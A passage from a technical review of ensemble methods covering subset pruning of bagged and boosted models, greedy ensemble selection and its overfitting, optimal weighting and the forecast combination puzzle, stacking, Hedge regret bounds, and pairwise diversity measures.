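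In regression, GASEN's relative error varied enormously around the average. It was 0.038 or less on five of the ten tasks but above 0.8 on three others, where the ensemble was only slightly better than a single network. The lowest was 0.001, on a task called SinC, where GASEN kept just 2.29 networks on average.

Averaging two or three typical networks can't plausibly produce such a figure. Unless their errors tend to cancel, the mean of two networks has at least half their average error, and the mean of three has at least a third. The networks that GASEN kept on SinC must therefore have had roughly 0.3% or less of a typical network's error, probably because some training runs failed badly and pushed up the typical error. If so, GASEN helped on this task mainly by leaving out the failed networks.

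The same reasoning suggests that the full ensemble did worse than its best member here. Unless errors cancel, a plain mean of 20 networks has at least a twentieth of their average error, or 0.05 on the relative scale. That is more than ten times the error of the best network that GASEN kept. Zhou and colleagues neither claimed nor tested this, since they didn't report how the best network in each pool performed. Their baseline was the average result of ten separately trained networks per fold, the easiest possible comparison. A network picked from the pool on validation data would have been a much stronger baseline on SinC, and comparing it with GASEN would have separated the benefit of choosing good networks from the benefit of combining them.

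Zhou and colleagues' analysis of bias and variance fits this explanation. In regression, GASEN reduced both, and on most tasks it reduced bias more than bagging or boosting did. Averaging alone can't lower the bias of networks from a single training procedure, but systematically removing the bad ones can, because it changes the expected prediction. Zhou and colleagues instead guess that GASEN reduces bias because it uses the training data efficiently by drawing its validation set from them, and they say this still needs rigorous analysis.

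This also reconciles their regression results with Mattei and Garreau's theorem about exchangeable members. All 20 networks in a GASEN pool came from the same procedure, so dropping some at random would not have helped on average. But after training, some networks were better than others, and GASEN had data to identify them.

### How often a subset wins

The 2002 conditions prove that a subset can beat the full ensemble. They don't determine how often it will, because that depends on the errors of the particular members. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, GASEN beat bagging on 13 of 20 tasks, which is some evidence of frequency, but only for pools of 20 tiny networks whose quality seems to have varied widely.

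*PSEO* (2025), a larger and more recent test, gives a less one-sided result. It used pools of trained models for 80 data sets, with a linear model that learned how to combine them. It tried 30 settings for choosing a subset, which differed in the number of models and in how much they favoured diversity. The chosen subset had a better average rank across the data sets than the full pool in 18 of the 30 settings, and a better one than the single best model in 29. Settings that ignored diversity did noticeably worse than the others. A learned combiner can give a poor model little weight, so removing that model beforehand may matter less than it would for a plain average.

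An ensemble can clearly outperform its average member and still fall well short of its best one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured this for ensembles of five language models on ten benchmarks. The average member answered 65.5% of the questions correctly, while the most common answer among the five was right 78.1% of the time. The best member, chosen using a separate half of the questions, scored 84.7%, more than six points above the ensemble. These ensembles would still count as a success against the kind of baseline that Zhou and colleagues used.

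## Pruning: choosing which members to keep

Pruning an ensemble requires searching through its subsets and scoring them on limited labelled data. GASEN searched with a genetic algorithm. Simpler methods are much faster and usually at least as accurate, and experiments with them suggest that scoring subsets reliably is a bigger problem than searching through them.

### Why the best subset can't be looked up

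An ensemble of N members has 2^N − 1 non-empty subsets, so each added member roughly doubles the number. A computer can score all of the roughly 34 million subsets of 25 members, but 100 members have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets, far too many for any computer to score.

Tamon and Xiang (2000), in *On the Boosting Pruning Problem*, showed that a fast algorithm that always finds the best subset is unlikely to exist. They considered a pool of classifiers whose weighted vote gets every training example right, and asked for the smallest group whose vote still does. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for every case of it would also give fast algorithms for many other problems for which none has been found in decades. Their proof starts from one of these, set cover, where the task is to find the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Unless P = NP, no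 fast algorithm can even guarantee a group within a certain factor of the smallest, and that factor grows with the size of the problem.

These results concern the worst case of finding the smallest group that makes no errors on the training data, and that group may not be the most accurate on new inputs. *Ensemble Pruning Via Semi-definite Programming* instead looks for a fixed number of classifiers that make few errors and rarely make the same ones. That problem is also NP-hard, but the paper reports good approximate solutions with a manageable amount of computation.

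### Building a subset one member at a time

Most practical methods are greedy. They start with one member and repeatedly add whichever remaining member gives the best combined score. Suppose four classifiers each choose between two categories on 12 validation inputs, and a tied vote counts as half right.

| Classifier | Inputs it gets wrong | Correct out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2 | 10 |
| Q | 1, 3, 4 | 9 |
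| R | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 8 |
| S | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7 |

The search begins with P, which has the highest score, and then tries P with each of the others. When ties count as half, a pair always scores the mean of its two members. P and Q therefore score 9.5, P and R score 9, and P and S score 8.5, so the search adds Q.

As the third member, R would lower the score to 9, because it fails on inputs where P or Q also fails. S would raise it to 11, so the search adds S. S is the least accurate of the four, but it never fails on the same input as P or Q, so the three together get only input 1 wrong. Adding R as a fourth member would lower the score to 9.5, less than P scores alone.

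The score fell from 10 to 9.5 before it rose to 11, so a search that stopped at the first decline would have kept only P. It is safer to build the whole sequence and then decide where to cut it. With 100 members, that means computing 5,050 scores.

A greedy search can still miss the best subset because it never revises an early choice. Margineantu and Dietterich (1997), in *Pruning Adaptive Boosting*, addressed this with a procedure called backfitting. After adding the third member and each later one, they removed each chosen member in turn and replaced it with whichever classifier then gave the lowest error. They repeated this until nothing changed or they reached a limit on the number of rounds.

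Margineantu and Dietterich (1997) mainly wanted to save memory. In one earlier text-to-speech project, the ensemble took up far more space than the dictionary it had learned from. They ran 50 rounds of AdaBoost on each of ten data sets and tried five ways of keeping fewer trees. Keeping only the earliest trees worked badly, so AdaBoost evidently doesn't produce its most useful trees first. The two best methods on average were greedy selection with backfitting, which they called reduce-error pruning, and a method that chose pairs of trees that rarely agreed.

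Reduce-error pruning produced some ensembles that were more accurate than the full one on four of the ten data sets, but heavy pruning substantially lowered accuracy on five. Martínez-Muñoz, Hernández-Lobato and Suárez (2009), in *An Analysis of Ensemble Pruning Techniques Based on Ordered Aggregation*, summarise later studies of boosting as finding no significant improvement in accuracy and sometimes a slight loss. They expected pruning to help more with bagging, where the trees come in no particular order.

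### Ordering bagged trees and stopping early

Adding bagged trees in random order typically lowers the ensemble's error until it levels off. Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues instead put the trees that work best together first. The error then dropped faster, reached a minimum well below the full ensemble's error, and rose again as they added the remaining trees. Both orderings end at the same error because the full ensemble contains the same trees.

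They tested this on 28 data sets, with 100 runs on each. In every run they bagged 100 decision trees, ordered them using the training data, and kept the first 21. The learning algorithm had trimmed each tree after growing it, so that the tree followed the training data less closely.

One of their most accurate ordering rules uses margins. An example's margin is the number of correct votes minus the number of wrong votes so far, divided by the size of the full ensemble. At each step, the rule adds the tree that brings the margins of all examples closest to a small positive target. Once an easy example reaches the target, more correct votes on it bring no benefit, so later choices depend mostly on the hard examples.

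With this rule, the 21 trees had a lower average error than all 100 on 27 of the 28 data sets. With the plain reduce-error rule, which omits backfitting, they did so on 24. The table gives error rates in per cent for six of the data sets, and its last column adds a comparison with fully grown trees.

| Data set | All 100 trimmed trees | 21 trimmed trees, margin rule | All 100 fully grown trees |
|---|---|---|---|
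| Glass | 29.8 | 24.4 | 23.2 |
| Sonar | 25.1 | 19.8 | 20.1 |
| Diabetes | 24.9 | 24.0 | 24.7 |
| Waveform | 23.0 | 19.9 | 19.7 |
| Spam | 7.2 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| Votes | 4.4 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Selecting 21 trees often gives a large gain over using all 100 trimmed trees, but using all 100 untrimmed trees gives a similar gain. Across the 28 data sets, the full untrimmed ensemble had a lower error than the 21 selected trees on 17, a higher error on ten and the same error on one. On average, the two approaches did not differ significantly. Pruning produced a much smaller ensemble that was about as accurate as the best simple alternative.

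Pruning the ensembles of fully grown trees to 21 members raised the error from 19.7% to 20.1% on the waveform data and from 24.7% to 25.8% on the diabetes data. A fully grown tree makes no errors on the sample it learned from, so it is hard to tell a good tree from a bad one using the training data.

The share of trees worth keeping depends on the size of the pool. Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this on the waveform data, using the reduce-error rule.

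| Trees in the pool | Trees kept at the lowest error | Share kept | Error at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9 | 82% | 23.3% |
| 25 | 17 | 68% | 21.7% |
| 51 | 25 | 49% | 20.8% |
| 101 | 37 | 37% | 20.2% |
| 251 | 65 | 26% | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 261 | 26% | 19.5% |

They found these minima using the test data, so nobody could have chosen the cut-off points in advance. But the minimum is broad, and they recommend keeping 20–40% of a pool of trimmed trees. In their main experiment, 21 trees out of 100 had an error of 20.6% under the same rule, only 0.4 percentage points above the lowest error for a pool of 101.

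Pruning also reduces error less as the training set grows. On Magic04, a set of telescope readings, reduce-error pruning lowered the error from 19.1% to 17.3% with 500 training examples, but only from 14.6% to 14.0% with 10,000.

Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues also compared greedy ordering with exhaustive search. For 100 ensembles of 25 trees, they searched every subset of each size for the one with the lowest training error. The exhaustive search found subsets with lower training error than greedy ordering did, but the two methods did about equally well on test data. The extra searching had mostly found subsets that fit the training examples by chance.

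### Choosing from a library of different models

Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (*Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*, 2004) applied greedy selection to thousands of models trained using many learning algorithms, each with many settings. Some models in such a library are much better than others, unlike in a bag of similar trees. Their method can optimise almost any performance measure, and they tested ten measures on seven problems.

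The version in common use today averages the members' probabilities and works like this:

1. Start with an empty ensemble.
2. Add the model whose inclusion gives the averaged prediction its best validation score. The same model can be added again in a later round.
3. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, often 50.
4. Go back to the round with the best validation score and keep that ensemble.

Repeated choices act as weights. If the search picks one model in 20 of 50 rounds, that model gets a weight of 0.4 in the final average. Models it never picks get a weight of zero and can be deleted. Some implementations skip the last step of the search, which is to return the best ensemble found in any round. *Q(D)O-ES* (2023) points out that Auto-Sklearn, an early system for automated machine learning, skipped this step, so its final ensemble might not be the best one the search had found, even on the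 validation data.

If the last step is included, the selected ensemble can't score worse on the validation data than the best single model, because the first round selects that model. This isn't guaranteed on new data.

### How selection overfits

The highest validation score overstates how good the chosen subset is, as it does when choosing a single member. The problem is worse with subsets because there are so many. If 1,000 subsets all had a true accuracy of 85% and their scores on 200 validation inputs were independent, the highest score would average 92% or 93%. Real subsets share members, which makes the overstatement smaller.

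An inflated score is harmless if the chosen subset is still a good one. But when the true differences between subsets are smaller than the noise in their scores, the search may discard useful members because they happened to fail on a few validation inputs.

With 200 validation examples, a single example changes accuracy by half a point. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) reports that greedy selection at this size often depended on one example. Several candidate ensembles would also tie exactly, which left the choice to an arbitrary rule. Scoring by cross-entropy largely avoids ties, because it responds to every change in the predicted probabilities.

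In *Bagging Ensemble Selection*, Sun and Pfahringer plotted results for data on customers who cancel a telephone contract. As they enlarged the library of models, the selected ensemble's validation score kept rising, but its test score peaked and then declined. Setting aside more data for validation helps only up to a point, because it leaves less for training. On the waveform data, the test score was highest when they held back 40% of the training set for selection, and it fell from 50% onwards.

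Martínez-Muñoz and colleagues found that holding data back for selection wasn't worthwhile with trimmed trees. With 500 Magic04 examples, the pruned ensemble's error was 17.3% when all the examples were used for both training and selection, and 18.0% when a third were reserved for selection. Reusing the data probably does little harm here because trimmed trees don't memorise their training data.

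Their tests with deliberately wrong labels suggest that a search fitted closely to its data is more easily harmed by label errors. With correct labels, a genetic algorithm that searched for the subset with the highest training accuracy had a lower test error than the full ensemble on eight of nine data sets. When they switched a fifth of the labels, it had a higher error on seven of the nine. The margin rule did better than the full ensemble on all nine data sets with correct labels and on seven with switched labels. The genetic algorithm probably selected trees because they reproduced the wrong labels, although the two methods also keep different numbers of trees, which may explain some of the difference.

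How badly a search overfits also depends on the metric it optimises. *CMA-ES for Post Hoc Ensembling in AutoML* (2023) reports that a numerical search over the members' weights overfitted when it optimised AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The search did not have this problem when it optimised balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each category.

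### Remedies and the evidence for them

Sun and Pfahringer list three precautions that Caruana and colleagues added to the basic search.

- **Selection with replacement.** Without it, the search soon runs out of good models and has to add weak ones. If it can pick a good model again, it can adjust the mixture gradually.
- **Starting from several good models.** In a small ensemble each new member changes the average a lot, so one lucky model can steer everything that follows. Starting with the top N models on the validation data makes the result depend less on any one of them.
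- **Bagging the selection.** One draws several random groups of models from the library, runs the search in each, and merges the results. A combination that scores well by luck can appear only in groups that contain all of its models.

Sun and Pfahringer then resampled the training examples as well as the models. They drew 50 bagged samples of the data. For each sample, they trained 100 randomised trees and ran the greedy search on the examples left out of that sample. They then averaged the 50 resulting ensembles. The averaged ensemble had a significantly higher AUC than the search with all three precautions on seven of ten data sets, and the difference was not significant on the other three. The largest gain was on a data set of poker hands, where AUC rose from 0.671 to 0.697. On every other data set the difference was below 0.01.

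Sun and Pfahringer also averaged all 5,000 trees. The search with the three precautions had a higher AUC than this plain average on five data sets, a lower one on four and the same on one, so it was not reliably better than keeping every tree. This fits the theory for members that are expected to be equally good, because the trees differed only in their random seeds and there were probably few bad ones to remove. Sun and Pfahringer recommend a more varied library. Their resampled version beat the plain average significantly on eight of the ten data sets, but resampling the data also changes how the trees are trained, so the improvement may not be due entirely to selection.

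### Selected ensembles in current systems for tabular data

Greedy selection is now routine for tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as medical records or sales figures). Automated machine learning systems already train many models while looking for a good one, so they can select an ensemble from them with little extra computation.

In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 carefully chosen data sets. For most kinds, they trained one default version and 200 versions with random settings, then ran greedy selection among them. After selection, the top three were two neural networks, TabM and RealMLP, and a boosted-tree method, LightGBM. CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, came fourth, but it would have ranked above all three without selection.

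Erickson and colleagues also simulated an ensemble selected from all the kinds of model together. It outperformed each kind on its own, including those that were already ensembles of their own versions, as well as version 1.3 of AutoGluon, a widely used automated system that had four hours to train on each data set. This is good evidence that selecting from dissimilar models can beat the best single kind. The ranking uses Elo ratings, which reflect how often one method beats another but not by how much.

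Even here, the models with the highest ratings didn't always get the largest weights in the combined ensemble, which is a sign of overfitting. Erickson and colleagues think this is probably because selection favours models that do better on validation data than on test data.

A year later, *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (Tanna, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reported a much less favourable result from a different pool, six tabular foundation models combined on 153 classification tasks. These models are large networks trained in advance, mostly on artificial tables. They read a new table's labelled rows as context and predict the remaining rows without further training.

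Greedy selection with 50 rounds had a mean accuracy of 88.1%, compared with an average of 87.2% for the six individual models. But the best single model, TabICLv2, was within 0.01 points of the ensemble. Weighting all six models by their validation scores gave 87.9%, which was significantly worse than TabICLv2 alone. Selection therefore avoided the loss of accuracy caused by the weaker models, but it gave no real gain over TabICLv2 and took about ten times as long to run.

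Only one of the six ensemble methods tested was significantly better than TabICLv2. That method feeds the models' predictions into a second layer of models and finishes with greedy selection. It gained 0.18 points and took 253 times as long.

Tanna and colleagues identified TabICLv2 as the best model on the same tasks they used for scoring, which favours it slightly. A user who had to pick one model in advance could easily have picked a worse one. TabICLv2 was the most accurate of the six on only about 46 of the 153 tasks, while TabPFNv2.5, which was less accurate overall, ranked first on about 52.

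The two studies probably differ because of their pools. Erickson and colleagues mixed trees, networks and foundation models, whereas the six models in the later study by Tanna and colleagues are all built in a similar way and tend to fail on the same rows. Tanna and colleagues leave open whether adding boosted trees to their pool would help.

Selection can also fail to help when the data contain no noise. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) tested models on values computed exactly from physical formulas. Selecting among differently tuned versions of one model measurably improved only RealMLP. For CatBoost, TabM and two simpler methods, the typical change was indistinguishable from zero, and the search usually returned the single best version. Without noise, the tuned versions all converge on the same function, so their remaining errors are similar.

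Recent versions of AutoGluon include foundation models in the pool. *FlexTab* (2026) found that version 1.5 did slightly better with one hour on its "extreme" setting than with four hours on its "best" setting. *FlexTab* says this is likely because the "extreme" setting makes better use of these newer models.

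## Weighting members, and guarantees against losing to the best one

A plain mean gives a weak member as much influence as a strong one, which causes much of the harm that weak members do. Pruning cuts a weak member's weight to zero, but a small weight is often better than none. For example, suppose three models have uncorrelated errors and mean squared errors of 1, 1 and 4. The plain mean of all three has an error of 0.667, and the mean of the two better models has an error of 0.5. Giving the third model a weight of 1/9 and the others 4/9 each lowers the error to 0.444.

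### The best weights for an average

If the weights wᵢ sum to one, the mean squared error of the weighted average is the sum of wᵢwⱼC_ij over all pairs i and j, including each member paired with itself. To find the minimum, imagine moving a little weight from one member to another. This lowers the ensemble's error if the member that gains weight has errors with a smaller average product with the ensemble's own error. At the minimum no such move can help, so this average product must be the same for every member:

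C_k1w₁ + C_k2w₂ + … + C_kNw_N = the same value for every member k.

These equations are solved by multiplying by the inverse of the table C, so the best weights are proportional to the inverse's row sums. The resulting error is 1 divided by the sum of all the inverse's entries. With uncorrelated errors, the inverse has 1/Eᵢ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each member's weight is proportional to 1/Eᵢ. In the example, the diagonal entries are 1, 1 and 0.25, which sum to 2.25, so the error is 1/2.25, or about 0.444.

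Even a very poor model can improve an ensemble if its errors are uncorrelated with the others'. For three such models with mean squared errors of 1, 1 and 10, the best weights give the poor model just under 5% of the total. The ensemble's mean squared error is then 0.476, slightly better than the 0.5 from averaging the two good models alone.

Using one member alone, or averaging any subset, is the same as choosing a particular set of weights. The best weights therefore can't do worse than the best member or the best subset, provided C is known exactly. This helps explain why GASEN did about as well when it weighted all 20 networks as when it kept only a few.

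When errors are correlated, the best weight for a weaker member can be zero or negative. For two members, with member 1 the better one, the weight of member 2 is

w₂ = (E₁ − C₁₂)/(E₁ + E₂ − 2C₁₂).

This is zero when C₁₂ equals E₁ and negative when C₁₂ is larger. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, gives the same condition for unbiased forecasts in terms of correlation. Both weights are positive only if the correlation is below the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger. If the weaker member's typical error is twice as large, its weight reaches zero at a correlation of 0.5.

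At a correlation of 0.8, the weights in this case are 4/3 and −1/3. The weaker member tends to miss in the same direction as the better one, but by more, so the best combination starts from the better prediction and moves away from the weaker one. If the better member forecasts 21 degrees and the weaker one forecasts 24, the combination is (4 × 21 − 24)/3 = 20 degrees. Its mean squared error is 20% lower than the better member's.

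Many people don't allow negative weights, because such weights make the result depend on the errors staying correlated in the same way. Zhou and colleagues require weights between 0 and 1, although the formula they derive for the best weights doesn't enforce this. Without negative weights, the best choice in the last example is to drop the weaker member. More generally, a new member should get a positive weight only if the average product of its errors and the errors of the best combination of the others is smaller than that combination's mean squared error.

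### The best weights for a vote

For votes between two options, Nitzan and Paroush worked out the best weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). If voters err independently and both options are equally likely beforehand, a voter with accuracy p should have a weight of

ln[p/(1 − p)],

the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short proof. One compares how probable the observed votes would be if each option were correct. Because the voters are independent, the ratio of these probabilities is the product of the odds of everyone who voted for one option, divided by the same product for the other. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the option with more weight behind it is also the more probable one.

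For voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the weights are about 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker voters have a combined weight of only 0.81, so the strongest voter always decides and the accuracy is 0.9, compared with 0.792 for a simple majority. It would take six voters with accuracy 0.6, all in agreement, to overrule the strongest, so with fewer than six the accuracy stays at 0.9.

Weak voters become useful sooner when there are two strong ones. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) considers five independent voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than either strong voter alone. The best weights raise accuracy to 92.7% by letting the two strong voters decide when they agree. When they disagree, a majority of the other three decides.

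Shapley and Grofman also point out that quite different weights can produce the same decisions. In their example, weights of 1/3 for each strong voter and 1/9 for each weak one give the same result as the logarithmic weights, because the same groups of voters win. A small error in a voter's estimated accuracy is therefore harmless unless it changes which groups can win. A weighted average is more sensitive, since any change in its weights changes its predictions.

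The formula has a serious problem with small samples, because a voter who is right on every test item gets an infinite weight. Someone with a true accuracy of 0.9 will get ten out of ten about 35% of the time, and could then overrule any number of voters with finite weights. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich suggest using the measured accuracy minus 1/2 as the weight instead. This keeps the weights finite, but they note that it can't take full advantage of a single very accurate voter, and that when the accuracies are unknown, no rule is best for every set of accuracies the voters might have.

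If voters are not independent, the best rule may not be a weighted vote. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which, and each of the others is independently right with probability 0.9. A unanimous vote must be wrong. A simple majority is right 81% of the time. Following two-to-one majorities but reversing unanimous votes is right 82% of the time, and no set of weights can reproduce that rule.

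### Why estimated weights often lose to equal ones

In practice, one has to estimate C from labelled examples, and the estimation errors carry over into the weights. If the members' errors are normally distributed with mean zero, regression theory gives the average cost. Weights fitted to n examples have an expected error above the minimum by a fraction

(N − 1)/(n − N).

With 20 members and 200 examples, this is 19/180, or about 11%. Whether estimating the weights is worthwhile depends on how much better the best weights are than equal ones. For uncorrelated errors of 1, 1 and 4, equal weights are 50% worse than the best weights, and estimated weights beat equal ones from eight examples onwards. For errors of 1, 1 and 1.2, equal weights are only 0.7% worse, and estimated weights beat them only with more than 270 examples.

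Near-duplicate members make the weights very unstable, because C is then nearly singular. Suppose two members each have a mean squared error of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.99. The best weights are 0.5 each. With 50 examples, the estimated mean squared errors could easily be 1.00 and 1.04, and the estimated mean product of their errors 1.01. The formula would give weights of 1.5 and −0.5.

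Such extreme weights do little damage while the two members stay nearly identical, giving an error of 1.015 against 0.995 for equal weights. But if the correlation between the members falls to 0.8 on new data, the error rises to 1.3 with the extreme weights, against 0.9 with equal weights. The main danger from near-duplicates is therefore that the relationship between them will change after the weights are set.

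In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using weights based on past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower squared error than either original. Many more elaborate weighting methods followed, but a plain average often beat them, a result Stock and Watson named the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews over 50 years of research and reports that simple averages are still hard to beat. In M4, a large forecasting competition, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly data.

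Claeskens and colleagues show the effect in a simulation. Each value in a series depends on the two before it, plus random noise. One forecast uses only the latest value, and the other uses only the value before that. They estimated the weights from 30 observations, a million times for each setting. The table gives the variance of the forecast error for four settings. The figures for the better forecast alone follow from the formulas in their paper.

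| Effect of the latest value and the one before | Better forecast alone | Equal weights | Estimated weights, ignoring correlation | Estimated best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 1.190 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 1.333 | 1.222 | 1.224 | 1.269 |
| 0.5 and −0.9 | 2.316 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |
| 0.5 and −0.1 | 1.010 | 1.077 | 1.068 | 1.049 |

In the top two rows, the forecasts are equally good, so equal weights are already the best, and estimating the weights raises the error by 3–4%. In the third row, one forecast is much better than the other, so equal weights do worse than the better forecast, and the estimated best weights are about 16% better than equal ones. In the bottom row, all three combinations do worse than the better forecast. With known weights, the best combination would have an error of about 1.009, a gain so small that any estimation error could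 erase it.

Claeskens and colleagues write that estimated weights generally do better when the two effects differ. This is true of the version that ignores correlation, but the estimated best weights did worse than equal weights in seven of the 13 settings where the effects differed and in all 13 where they were the same.

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, also blame estimation error. They support the common advice to ignore correlations between forecast errors, which means weighting each member by the inverse of its mean squared error. In the simulation, this was never more than about 1.2% worse than equal weights and was sometimes much better. But the weights don't account for whether a member adds anything new. In the bottom row of the table, this method gave the better forecast an average weight of 0.54, although the best weight was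 slightly above 1.

Wang and colleagues describe two other remedies. One is to forbid negative weights, an approach that did at least as well as a simple average in one set of studies. The other is to pull the estimated weights towards equality. Both make the estimates more stable but may do worse than the true best weights would.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) offers a different explanation. Researchers usually fit the forecasting models first and the weights afterwards. Frazier and colleagues show that tests comparing the resulting combinations can have low power, meaning they often miss a real advantage of optimised weights. More efficient estimation, where feasible, avoids the problem. This may explain some of the published comparisons, but not the simulation by Claeskens and colleagues, which measured errors over a million runs and didn't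 need to estimate the forecasting models.

Even a combination learned from large amounts of data may gain little over a simple average. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trained a neural network to combine two kinds of forecast directly and compared it with an equal average of two separate networks. The learned combination did better in only about 49–59% of cases, depending on the data set. When equal weights are close to the best ones, estimating the weights more accurately can't help much.

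### Stacking and the super learner

Stacking trains a second model to combine the members' predictions. This model can be a weighted average or something more flexible. It must learn from predictions on examples that the members didn't train on, so it doesn't give too much weight to members that have memorised their training data.

The super learner is a version of stacking with a proven guarantee. van der Laan, Polley and Hubbard (2007), in *Super Learner*, describe it as follows:

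1. Divide the n training examples into V parts, often ten.
2. For each part, train every member on the other parts and record its predictions for the part left out.
3. Fit the combining rule to these predictions, so that it minimises their combined error.
4. Retrain every member on all the data and apply the combining rule to their predictions.

Their guarantee concerns excess error, which is the amount by which a model's mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. It says that, for any δ above zero,

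expected excess error of the chosen combination ≤ (1 + δ) × expected excess error of the best candidate + C(δ) × V × log(n)/n.

The candidates are all the combining rules that the method considers, such as a fine grid of weights, and C(δ) is a constant that depends on δ. Statisticians call the guarantee an oracle inequality, because only someone who knew the true distribution of the data could be sure of picking the best candidate. The guarantee applies relative to the best member if the candidates include each member on its own, and also relative to the best equally weighted subset if they include equal weights on every subset.

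The proof assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the outcomes and predictions are bounded, and that the number of candidates doesn't grow too fast with n. The inequality applies to members trained on all but one of the V parts, which may be less accurate than members trained on all the data. It also holds on average over possible data sets, so the super learner can lose to its best member on any particular one. The guarantee doesn't apply if new data come from a different distribution.

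The last term shrinks as n grows, but it can still be very large for ordinary sample sizes. *The joint survival super learner* (2024) gives the inequality with explicit constants for a method that predicts which of four states a patient will be in over time. With 20 candidates, five parts, 1,000 patients, a time span of one unit and an allowance of twice the best candidate's error, the last term is about 13.5, although the error being bounded can never exceed 2. Bringing the term below 0.01 would take about 1.35 million patients. The method may well perform far better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't establish this for 1,000 patients.

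### Hedge

*A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) studied a problem in which predictions arrive one at a time and the weights can change after each one. The guarantee for its algorithm, Hedge, doesn't require the data to come from a fixed distribution.

Every member starts with a weight of 1. In each round, Hedge picks a member at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses its prediction. Hedge then receives every member's loss, which must lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies each member's weight by e^(−η × loss), so members with larger losses lose influence faster. The learning rate, η, is a small positive number.

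Regret is Hedge's expected total loss minus the total loss of the best member in hindsight. To limit it, one compares two facts about the total weight. After T rounds, the total is at least the best member's own weight, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that member's total loss. But the total starts at N, and in each round it shrinks to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous size, where ℓ is Hedge's expected loss in that round. Combining these facts over all the rounds gives

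regret ≤ ln(N)/η + ηT/8.

The best choice of η is √(8 ln(N)/T), which gives

regret ≤ √(T ln(N)/2).

With 20 classifiers and 10,000 inputs, the regret is at most about 122 errors, or 1.2 percentage points. If the best classifier makes 500 errors, Hedge makes at most about 622 on average. The learning rate is about 0.049, so a classifier that has made 100 more errors than the best one has less than 1% of the best one's weight. With only 100 inputs, the limit is about 12 errors, or 12 percentage points, which is too weak to be very useful.

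| Number of inputs | Most extra errors, on average, with 20 members | As a share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 122 | 1.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,224 | 0.12% |

The guarantee holds for any sequence of inputs, even one that someone has designed to cause trouble, as long as they can't foresee the random draws. Hedge needs the correct answer after every round so it can score all the members. One also has to know roughly how many rounds there will be, or use a version that adjusts the learning rate as it goes.

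For classification, Hedge's guarantee depends on drawing a member at random. A weighted vote, like a plain one, can have up to twice the average error of its members, so replacing the draw with a vote would raise the limit in the example with 500 errors from 622 to about 1,245. Squared error, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is convex, so Hedge can use the weighted average of the predictions and keep the original guarantee.

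Hedge is guaranteed not to do much worse than the best member, but it isn't guaranteed to do better. It updates each member's weight using only that member's losses, so the updates don't reward a group of members whose errors cancel. A solution is to treat every subset of the members as a separate competitor, with its own combined prediction. With 20 members and 10,000 inputs, the limit on regret against the best subset is about 263 errors. That is only about 140 errors more than the limit against the best member, or 1.4 percentage points of error rate, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of competitors. However, this method requires updating more than a million weights after every input.

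Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues proved upper and lower limits on regret for the closely related problem of predicting with expert advice. In most cases the two limits have the same leading constant, so no other algorithm could do much better on the hardest sequences. On easier sequences, such as those where one member is clearly better on average throughout, regret can be much smaller than the upper limit.

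## Measuring diversity and testing whether it predicts a gain

Whether a vote beats its best member depends on which members are wrong on the same cases. Researchers have long tried to summarize this pattern in a single number, a measure of diversity, that would show whether a group of classifiers is worth combining. On their own, most of these measures are poor predictors of the gain from voting, partly because they also change with the members' accuracy.

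### Four measures from one table

For any two classifiers, each input falls into one of four groups: both are right, only the first is right, only the second is right, or both are wrong. The table shows the number of inputs in each group for two pairs from the invented example of five classifiers and 100 inputs.

| Pair | Both right (a) | Only the first right (b) | Only the second right (c) | Both wrong (d) |
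|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| D and E | 68 | 2 | 2 | 28 |

Disagreement is the share of inputs on which exactly one of the two members is right, and double fault is the share on which both are wrong. With two categories, this disagreement equals the disagreement rate in the earlier sections. With more categories, two members can give different wrong answers, which the earlier rate counts as disagreements but measures based on this table don't.

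The Q statistic, which dates from 1900, and the error correlation ρ both compare the inputs on which the pair succeed or fail together with those on which they split:

Q = (ad − bc)/(ad + bc)

ρ = (ad − bc)/√[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Q and ρ are both around 0 if the classifiers err independently, and positive if they tend to fail on the same inputs. Q reaches 1 if one classifier fails only on inputs where the other also fails, whereas ρ reaches 1 only if the two fail on exactly the same inputs. ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two classifiers' lists of right and wrong answers. It differs from the error correlation in the section on averaging, which included any bias that the members share.

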